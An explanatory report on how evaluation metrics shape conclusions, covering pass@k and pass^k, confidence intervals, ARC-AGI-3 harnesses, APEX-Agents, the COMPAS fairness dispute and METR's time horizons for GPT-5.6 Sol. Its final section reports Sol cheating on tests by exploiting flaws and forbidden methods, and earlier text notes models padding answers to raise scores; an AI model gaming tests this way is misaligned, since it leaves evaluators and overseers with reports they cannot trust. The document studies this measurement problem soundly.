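# Choosing and disclosing metrics in AI evaluation reports that readers interpret differently

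## How test results become a reported number

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which evaluators give an AI system a set of tasks, grade what it produces and summarise the grades. Developers publish evaluations when they release models, and companies, research groups and government institutes run their own. One evaluation can produce a detailed assessment, with thousands of graded attempts, results by task, error analysis and notes on the limits of the test. Most readers see only the headline metric, the one or two numbers in the title, summary or main chart. A metric is a rule that turns results into a number, and two defensible rules can lead readers of much the same evidence to different conclusions.

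For example, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player must work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software, tools and instructions through which a model runs in a test, and the difference between the two harnesses accounts for most of the gap. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, but that matters little, since the scores at the maximum setting are 62.7% and 98.6%.

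The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score and describes the benchmark as saturated. Nobody disputes either number. ARC Prize treats one as a comparison of models under a single minimal interface and the other as a measure of how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it.

### From attempts to a headline

Evaluators make several choices when they turn raw attempts into a published figure, and the choices they make after testing can matter as much as those they make before. For instance, one set of test runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol yielded three estimates of its time horizon, the length of task at which evaluators expect a model to succeed half the time. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work from Mercor, which sells evaluations and training data, illustrates most of these choices.

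**Choice of tasks.** For the original version of *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), 256 experts built 480 tasks, divided equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The equal split was a choice to give each field the same weight in the overall score. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first overall with 24.0%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 23.0%, only because it led in law by 25.9% to 18.9%. GPT-5.2 scored higher in banking and in consulting, so a bank and a law firm should interpret the overall ranking differently.

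The **success rule** is the condition an attempt must meet to count as a success. Each APEX-Agents task has a rubric of one to ten requirements, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. A rubric score is the share of requirements met, so it gives partial credit. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 passed 34.2% of the time and had a mean rubric score of 50.9%.

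Where graders award points on a scale, evaluators must also decide what score counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, sets the threshold at 0.75. The ranking of models changed only slightly when the threshold was moved to 0.70 (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order) or 0.80 (0.93). At 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74.

The **denominator** is the set of tasks, attempts or people over which evaluators calculate a rate. The usual difficulty is how to count attempts that end without an answer. Vidgen and colleagues count any run longer than 250 steps as a failure. On Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) counts system errors as failures, including failed calls to the model's interface. Excluding such attempts would raise the success rate of any model that had them, without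 any change in the model.

**Aggregation.** This is the way evaluators combine results from many tasks or attempts into one figure. It needs a worked example, which follows below.

A score means little without another to compare it with, and both must come from the same test. In July 2026, Mercor's researchers noticed that models were raising their scores by offering several answers where the task called for one. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised benchmark, released that September, which gives such an answer zero on the requirement concerned. The revision also has fewer tasks, clearer specifications and a new judge model (the AI system that does the grading). Comparing a version 1.1 score with the original 24.0% therefore cannot show how much models have improved. Rankings also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led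 with 68.6% when version 1.1 was released, and a later Mercor leaderboard lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%.

**Wording.** The original APEX-Agents paper reports in its abstract that Gemini 3 Flash achieved the highest score, but adds in its introduction that the lead over GPT-5.2 is not statistically significant. Someone who reads only the abstract will see a winner, even though the results don't clearly separate the two models.

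### Three ways to combine repeated attempts

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so careful evaluators run each task several times. Three metrics are in common use for combining the results:

- **pass@1** is the average chance that one attempt succeeds.
- **pass@k** is the average chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the average chance that all k attempts succeed.

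Pass@k suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick the one good answer out of several. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work that has to go right every time.

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and succeeds in c of them. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the standard estimates for that task are:

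pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model succeeds in two of four attempts at a task and k = 2, there are six pairs of attempts. Five pairs contain at least one success and one contains two successes, so pass@2 is 5/6 and pass^2 is 1/6. Evaluators then average these values over all tasks. When k equals the number of attempts, pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, and pass^k is the share that it solved every time.

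Now take two invented models that each attempt 10 tasks 4 times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved on all 4 attempts | 5 | 6 |
| Tasks solved on 2 of 4 attempts | 3 | 1 |
| Tasks never solved | 2 | 3 |
| pass@1 | 65% | 65% |
| pass@4 | 80% | 70% |
| pass^4 | 50% | 60% |

Each model attempted ten tasks four times. Model A solved five tasks on all four attempts and three tasks on two attempts, for 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 26 successes in 40 attempts. Model B solved six tasks on all four attempts and one task on two attempts, for 6 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 26 successes. The models therefore tie at 65% on pass@1. Model A leads on pass@4, which counts tasks solved at least once, by eight tasks to seven. Model B leads on pass^4, which counts tasks solved every time, by six tasks to five.

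A programmer who can test each answer and try again would prefer Model A. A company that wants refunds processed without anyone checking them would prefer Model B. Based on these figures, someone who asks once and uses the answer has no reason to prefer either model. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model can carry out a dangerous task at all would look at pass@4, because a single success may be enough to do harm.

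Readers can't recover these differences from the 65%. Raising 0.65 to the fourth power gives 18%, far below either model's true pass^4, because successes cluster on the same tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore calculates each metric task by task before averaging.

Real results show the same pattern. On APEX-Agents 1.1, Bennett and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass^4 of any model, 56.3%, but a lower pass@4 than models with a similar pass@1. The contrast is much larger on Thinkingbox, where models attempt each of 507 tasks 20 times. Li and colleagues measured pass@1 at 58% for GPT-6 Astra and 57% for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks on all 20 attempts, compared with 68 for Kimi-K3.

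Pass@k and pass^k mean little unless the report states k. In an example from the engineer Brooker (2026), a 20-sided die with one face counted as success has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of 99.4%. Pass^k, which measures consistency, instead falls as k rises. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

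### What a confidence interval covers

Many reports print a range beside the score. A confidence interval is a range of values compatible with the data under a stated statistical method, and what it covers depends on that method. Vidgen and colleagues report a 95% interval of 20.7% to 27.3% for Gemini 3 Flash's score of 24.0%. They calculated it by drawing 480 tasks at random from their set of 480, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score for each of 10,000 such draws. The interval describes how much the score might have changed if the experts had written other tasks of the same kind.

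Chance enters an average score in two places, the selection of tasks and the outcome of each attempt. For M tasks with N attempts each, Milletarì and Kundu derive a variance that one can write as

(τ² + s²/N) / M

where τ² is the spread of true success rates between tasks and s² is the average variance of a single attempt. More attempts shrink only the s² term, while more tasks shrink both. Evaluators who treat repeated attempts as if they were new tasks therefore get intervals that are too narrow. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found that this mistake made the standard error almost three times too small.

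If each invented model's 40 attempts were treated as 40 separate tasks, its 65% score would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Because the attempts cover only 10 tasks, the margin is wider, at roughly 26 points for Model A and 29 for Model B. Their leads on pass@4 and pass^4 each amount to a single task, which is no basis for predicting how they would do on other work.

For readers who care only about the tasks in the benchmark, τ² drops out. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST, the US standards agency, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for estimated performance on a broader population of similar questions.

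Even on a fixed set of tasks, a score based on one attempt per task depends a good deal on luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 software repairs, with each configuration tested ten times. The gap between a configuration's best and worst result ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An announced gain of two or three points from single runs may therefore be due to chance.

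Intervals usually leave out other errors. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of how to train models to behave well, is unusually explicit that its intervals cover variation across test items but not mistakes by the judge model or differences between training runs. Vidgen and colleagues checked their own judge against 747 human labels and found it wrong on 11, so they advise caution about differences below one point. Running more attempts also cannot fix a set of tasks that does not resemble the reader's work. Sampling error explains little of the 37-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, and a reader could not infer one score from an interval around the other.

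### Who reads the number, and why readers disagree

Developers use scores to decide whether a change improved a model and whether to release it. Buyers use them to choose between products or decide whether to let one work unsupervised. Regulators decide whether a system meets a legal condition or needs further safeguards. Safety researchers want to know whether a dangerous ability or failure exists and how often it appears. Journalists must choose a sentence that the public will take as the finding.

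An average accuracy may be enough for a developer tracking overall progress but not for a regulator concerned with discrimination, because it can hide differences between groups. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but was wrong for 34.7% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

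When readers do reach different conclusions, there are three common causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

The programmer and the refund company disagree about Models A and B because they need different things, so further testing would not resolve their disagreement. An evaluator can help by reporting both figures or by stating which use the headline figure is meant for.

When a report doesn't define its metrics, readers cannot tell what a number measures. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that papers often report only pass@1 and rarely state how many runs they used to calculate it. Definitions can also conflict between documents. Mercor's leaderboard page *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, in a version from before 1.1, names the mean rubric score as its primary ranking metric, while the original paper ranks by pass@1. Grok 4.5's scores on those two metrics differ by almost 17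 points. Disclosing these details would remedy the problem, and standards bodies have begun to ask for such disclosure.

**Misreading of a disclosed definition.** *AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a system for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. It prints the pass^k formula, calculates 2.2% for k = 8, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. The arithmetic is correct, since only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of the ten trials avoids both failures. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time (0.8^8). Although the formula gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of the whole test, ten trials are too few to treat a single result as a forecast.

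Thinkingbox reports a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, although the model solved only 68 of 507 tasks (13.4%) on every attempt. Li and colleagues explain in an appendix that they chose a formula that gives some credit to tasks with fewer than 20 successes. A reader who knows only the usual definition will think the model solved 17.6% of tasks on every attempt.

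## The COMPAS dispute: one set of court records, two verdicts on fairness

COMPAS is a software tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing further crimes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, analysed the same records and concluded that the scores were not biased. ProPublica examined how the tool had labelled defendants who did and did not reoffend, while Northpointe examined how often each label proved correct. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls COMPAS the most extensively studied case in algorithmic fairness.

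### The records and the two calculations

Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS scores mainly to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that its reporters obtained records of 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched names and birth dates to criminal records up to April 2016. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor local offences.

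The comparison of errors covers 7,214 defendants, of whom 6,150 were Black or white. ProPublica grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide for practitioners says both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
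| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

Both sides' metrics come from these eight counts. They differ in the denominator:

- The **base rate** (p) is the share of a group with a new arrest. It was 51% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454).
- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool labelled higher risk. It was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488).
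- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool labelled low risk. It was 28% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48% for white defendants (461 of 966).
- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of higher-risk labels that proved correct. It was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854).

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that most readers saw, had the false positive and false negative rates in its table and the words "biased against blacks" under its headline. Northpointe rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, based on how often each label was wrong. By ProPublica's counts, 37% of higher-risk labels were wrong for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, a small difference in the opposite direction. ProPublica had also published the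 positive predictive values (the share of higher-risk labels that were correct) on its methods page and described them as roughly the same, but it chose to lead with the false positive and false negative rates.

The wording of the article's table made the two metrics easy to confuse. One row, "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", gives 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. A reader could take this to mean that 44.9% of the higher-risk labels given to Black defendants were wrong, but the actual figure was 37%. Northpointe accused ProPublica of presenting one kind of error as the other. ProPublica denied it, but made this mistake in a July 2016 reply, describing the 45% as a share of "black, higher risk defendants".

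### Why the metrics could not all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation links the four rates. Take a group of N people, of whom pN reoffend. The tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of those who reoffend, which gives pN(1 − FNR) true positives. It wrongly flags a share FPR of the other (1 − p)N people, which gives (1 − p)N × FPR false positives. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive:

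(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the term p/(1 − p) can differ between them, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two invented groups of 600 people.

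| | Group A, base rate 50% | Group B, base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Correctly flagged | 195 | 117 |
| Wrongly flagged | 130 | 78 |
| PPV | 195 of 325 = 60% | 117 of 195 = 60% |
| FPR | 130 of 300 = 43% | 78 of 420 = 19% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who does not reoffend has a 43% chance of being flagged in Group A and a 19% chance in Group B.

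The identity shows that a tool with equal PPVs would have had unequal error rates in Broward County, but not that the gap had to be as large as it was. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates accounts for a factor of 1.63, and the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants multiplies the ratio by 0.85. The remaining factor of 1.38 arises because the tool flagged 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and only 52% of the white defendants who did. However, Chouldechova calculated that closing the gap in false positives while keeping PPVs equal would have required the false negative rate for Black defendants to rise from 28% to about 70%.

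Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration requires that, in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- People who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups.
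- People who do not reoffend must also have the same average score in both groups.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so each group must satisfy

(1 − p)x + py = p

If the base rates differ, the only values of x and y that satisfy the equation for both groups are x = 0 and y = 1. The tool must then give a score of 0 to everyone who does not reoffend and 1 to everyone who does. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

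Chouldechova's identity, which concerns yes-or-no labels, has the same two exceptions and a third, in which no flag is ever wrong. The false positive rate is then zero in both groups, even if the tool misses some people who reoffend. Both results apply to any method of prediction, including a judge's estimates. Neither proves that COMPAS was fair, or that a better tool could not have made fewer errors in both groups.

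### Objections to ProPublica's analysis

*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, September 2016) argued that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on the wrong people. Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people under supervision after their cases were decided, and ProPublica had studied defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the sample by saying that Broward County mainly uses the scores before trial. The objection limits what the data can show about COMPAS elsewhere but does not make the Broward error rates wrong.

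Flores and colleagues also objected to combining medium and high scores. In their reanalysis of 5,278 defendants, counting only high scores as positive reduced the false positive rate from 42% to 14% for Black defendants and from 22% to 5% for white defendants. They emphasised how far both rates fell. ProPublica, which had run the same check, emphasised that Black defendants were now three times as likely to receive a false high-risk label, rather than twice. The gap had narrowed from 20 percentage points to 9 while the ratio had grown, so each side could cite the change that supported its case. The stricter cut-off also raised the false negative rates, to 62% for Black defendants and 80% for white defendants.

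Both sides ran regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant. ProPublica predicted the score from race, age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. Flores and colleagues predicted later arrests from the score, race, age and sex, and found that race didn't significantly improve the prediction once the score was included. These findings don't contradict each other, because ProPublica compared the scores of people with the same outcome, as a false positive rate does, while Flores and colleagues compared the outcomes of people with the same score, as PPV does.

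Rudin, Wang and Coker later cast doubt on ProPublica's regression in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They estimated how the secret formula uses age and found that, after removing that effect, the score does not necessarily depend on race. This finding concerns how the tool computes its scores and does not change the measured error rates.

### An error that both sides missed

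ProPublica intended to study people it could follow for two years, which meant nobody scored after 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it had applied this limit only to people with no new arrest. It had kept 998 people whom the county scored after that date and who had a new arrest. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues used the same data without noticing. Removing the 998 gives these figures:

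| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| FPR | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The false positive rates did not change because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, whom the error did not affect. ProPublica's main finding therefore held despite the mistake in its data. Northpointe's metric, PPV, remained fairly close between the groups, but the share of higher-risk labels that were correct fell from 61% to 52% for all defendants. Anyone who had accepted the tool because of the higher figure had reason to reconsider.

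### Rearrest is not the same as reoffending

Every figure so far counts arrests, but police never identify many of the people who commit crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch reoffenders from one group than from another, the difference in the groups' arrest rates will not match the difference in their reoffending rates.

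Suppose that half the people in each invented group reoffend, but police catch all of the reoffenders in Group A and only 60% of those in Group B. The arrest records would then show the base rates used above, 50% and 30%. If police caught flagged and unflagged reoffenders in Group B at the same rate, the 117 flagged people with a new arrest would represent 195 flagged reoffenders, which is everyone the tool flagged in that group. The tool's flags would be correct 100% of the time in Group B and 60% in Group A, even though the arrest records show 60% for both. The actual false positive rate would be 0% in Group B and 43% in Group A.

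Nobody knows how far Broward County resembles this extreme example, because its records include arrests but not undetected crimes. Bias in policing could also affect the scores, since COMPAS draws partly on criminal records, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that racial profiling influences prior arrests. Flores and colleagues accept that the justice system may be biased, but argue that different arrest rates are not evidence of bias in the test. That defence is enough for a tool meant to predict arrests, but it is weaker if a judge treats the score as a prediction of crime.

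### Choosing between the metrics

Disclosing both metrics settles what happened in the records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right because they measured different things. Readers still have to check which defendants each rate covers. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) summarises ProPublica's finding as a disparity "despite similar reoffending rates", but the rates across the sample were 51% and 39%. The rates were similar among defendants labelled higher risk.

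Disclosure cannot settle which metric should decide whether the tool is fair, because the two sides wanted different things from it. A judge sees the score before anyone knows what the defendant will do, and needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that otherwise the judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. Flores and colleagues add that the criterion for bias in professional standards for educational and psychological tests is whether a given score predicts the same outcome in each group. In their reanalysis, 75% of high-scoring Black defendants and 73% of high-scoring white defendants had a new arrest. Among low-scoring defendants, the figures were 35% and 29%.

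For a defendant who would not reoffend, the false positive rate is the risk of being wrongly labelled higher-risk. Chouldechova showed that when this label brings a fixed extra penalty, the average difference in penalty between groups, among people who do not reoffend, is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the Broward rates and an extra 12 months in custody, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. But where a high score leads to help instead of punishment, a false positive may do no harm, and a false negative may deny someone support.

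Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a metric. Chouldechova suggests that, at least in some cases, it may be better to equalise the error rates and accept unequal PPVs, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. Two defendants with the same score could then receive different labels because of their race, which supporters of calibration want to avoid. Combining the measures does not avoid the choice, because the overall verdict depends on the weight given to each, as *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) shows with the COMPAS data.

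## GPT-5.6 Sol: three time horizons from one set of test runs

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all based on the same attempts at the same tasks, and endorsed none of them. The model had cheated in some of the attempts. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

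People far outside the research community read METR's chart of time horizons by release date. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a feature in The Indian Express, describes Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off, and AI companies competing for the highest score. The chart shows only one time horizon per model, and for Sol the choice of rule would have changed that figure by a factor of more than 20.

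### From human working times to a curve

A time horizon expresses what a model can do in terms of how long the same work takes people. METR introduced the metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The set of tasks it used for Sol, called Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. The calculation has four steps:

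1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable measurements and relies on an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.
2. The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Human reviewers check any attempts that look like cheating.
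3. METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

METR writes the curve with two numbers for each model, h and β. If t is the human time for a task and p the chance that the model succeeds, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

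When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80% this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, β. Two invented models with the same 50% horizon illustrate this.

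| | Model C, β = 1 | Model D, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% horizon | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Predicted success on a 1-hour task | 89% | 74% |
| Predicted success on a 32-hour task | 20% | 33% |

Model C is the better choice for someone with many one-hour jobs, while Model D is better for a job that takes a person most of a week, provided somebody can tell whether it has succeeded. Readers can't learn either fact from the headline figure of 8 hours.

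METR calculates its confidence intervals by randomly resampling the groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The intervals don't account for errors in the human times or for the choice of what counts as a success. The three Sol estimates differ in that choice.

### Three ways to count an attempt that cheated

METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting flaws in the test or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task within its intended limits. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

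| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the tasks' reliable range |

A hypothetical model attempts a 16-hour task eight times. It cheats in five attempts, solves the task honestly in one, and fails honestly in two. Its success rate is 1 in 8 (13%) if cheating counts as failure, 1 in 3 (33%) if the cheating attempts are discarded, and 6 in 8 (75%) if cheating counts as success. If it had cheated in all eight, the first rate would be 0%, the second undefined, and the third 100%. Counting cheating as success changes what qualifies as a success, while discarding the attempts changes the denominator.

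The 11.3-hour time horizon estimates the length of task that Sol will complete half the time by permitted means when it chooses its own approach. That is useful to a company deciding whether to let Sol work unsupervised. It is also the right figure for comparing Sol with other models, because METR applies the same rule to them. But it may underestimate what Sol can do, because Sol might have been able to complete some tasks without the shortcuts it took.

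The estimate of more than 270 hours measures the length of tasks that Sol can get past the automatic scoring by any means. Hours stop making sense as a unit here because METR timed people doing the work, not looking for flaws in the test. Sol can therefore get credit for a day's work by exploiting a flaw in minutes.

Discarding the cheating attempts is neutral only if the model cheats at random. If it cheats mainly on certain tasks, those tasks drop out. METR found that discarding left no data for several informative long tasks. A strong model passes most of the short tasks, so the long ones give the most information about where its success rate falls to half. With several of them gone, the remaining data barely constrained the curve, and the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

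Cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success under all three rules. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Another evaluator who gave Sol the same tasks with different instructions could therefore get a time horizon other than 11.3 hours, even under the same rule.

METR still reached a conclusion about risk, in a report that OpenAI had the right to review before publication. It judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable when a measurement fails, but the judgment assumes the trend, so it cannot also count as evidence for the trend.

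Transformer's article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* described Sol's 11.3-hour estimate as roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but below Claude Mythos. Sol's estimate would be far above both under either of the other rules, but a fair ranking under that rule would require METR to rescore the other two models in the same way.

### Working time, whole jobs and reliability

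Readers often misinterpret a time horizon even when nobody disputes the number. The most common mistake is to think that a model with an 8-hour horizon works on its own for eight hours. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the hours describe the difficulty of the task. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Short tasks also don't add up to a long horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

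An 8-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. METR timed people who were new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be, and someone who already knows the code would often be faster. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. Nine months after the original paper appeared, one of its main authors, writing for METR, estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

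A 50% horizon of two hours also doesn't mean that every two-hour task has an even chance of success. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it solved about two-thirds at least once. A user who learns which tasks it reliably completes can delegate those with some confidence, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

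Some work is worth handing to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR publishes no 99% horizon, and a METR author estimates that one would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. Almost none of those tasks could be broken, because if 2% were, even a perfect model would score 98% and its 99% horizon would be zero.

### Too few long tasks

Sol's figures were fragile partly because the tests had become almost too easy for the models. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so both 71 and 270 hours come from extending the curve past the last data point. The data for long tasks within that limit are also weak. When it released the set, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

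In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Two of Sol's three estimates exceed that limit, and so does much of the interval around the third. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, described an earlier case of the same problem. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was double that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, and seemed to show progress accelerating, but its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

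With so little data on long tasks, the estimated horizons depend more on how the curve is fitted. Until 3 March 2026, METR's procedure included a regularisation term, a penalty on steep slopes. This made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty's effect lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The mistake prompted METR to test what other defensible choices would do to its results.

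| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different shape of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others | Lower for most recent models |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the leading models (anywhere from 0% to 60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0% to 50%) |
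| Treat every task over 8 hours as 8 hours long | 10% to 15% lower for recent models | Less affected |

In one test, METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon, METR's headline metric, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. In the real data, the model occasionally fails a very easy task, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. Because the set has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve, the shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon shortens and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than 2 hours.

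The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 without public tasks came almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems on which it did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. Human completion times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

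METR concludes that reasonable modelling alternatives generally give horizons within the published intervals. It also concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than any modelling decision, often moving a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Both conclusions are true, but most of the changes METR tried lower the leading models' 50% horizons, and an interval doesn't show this tendency.

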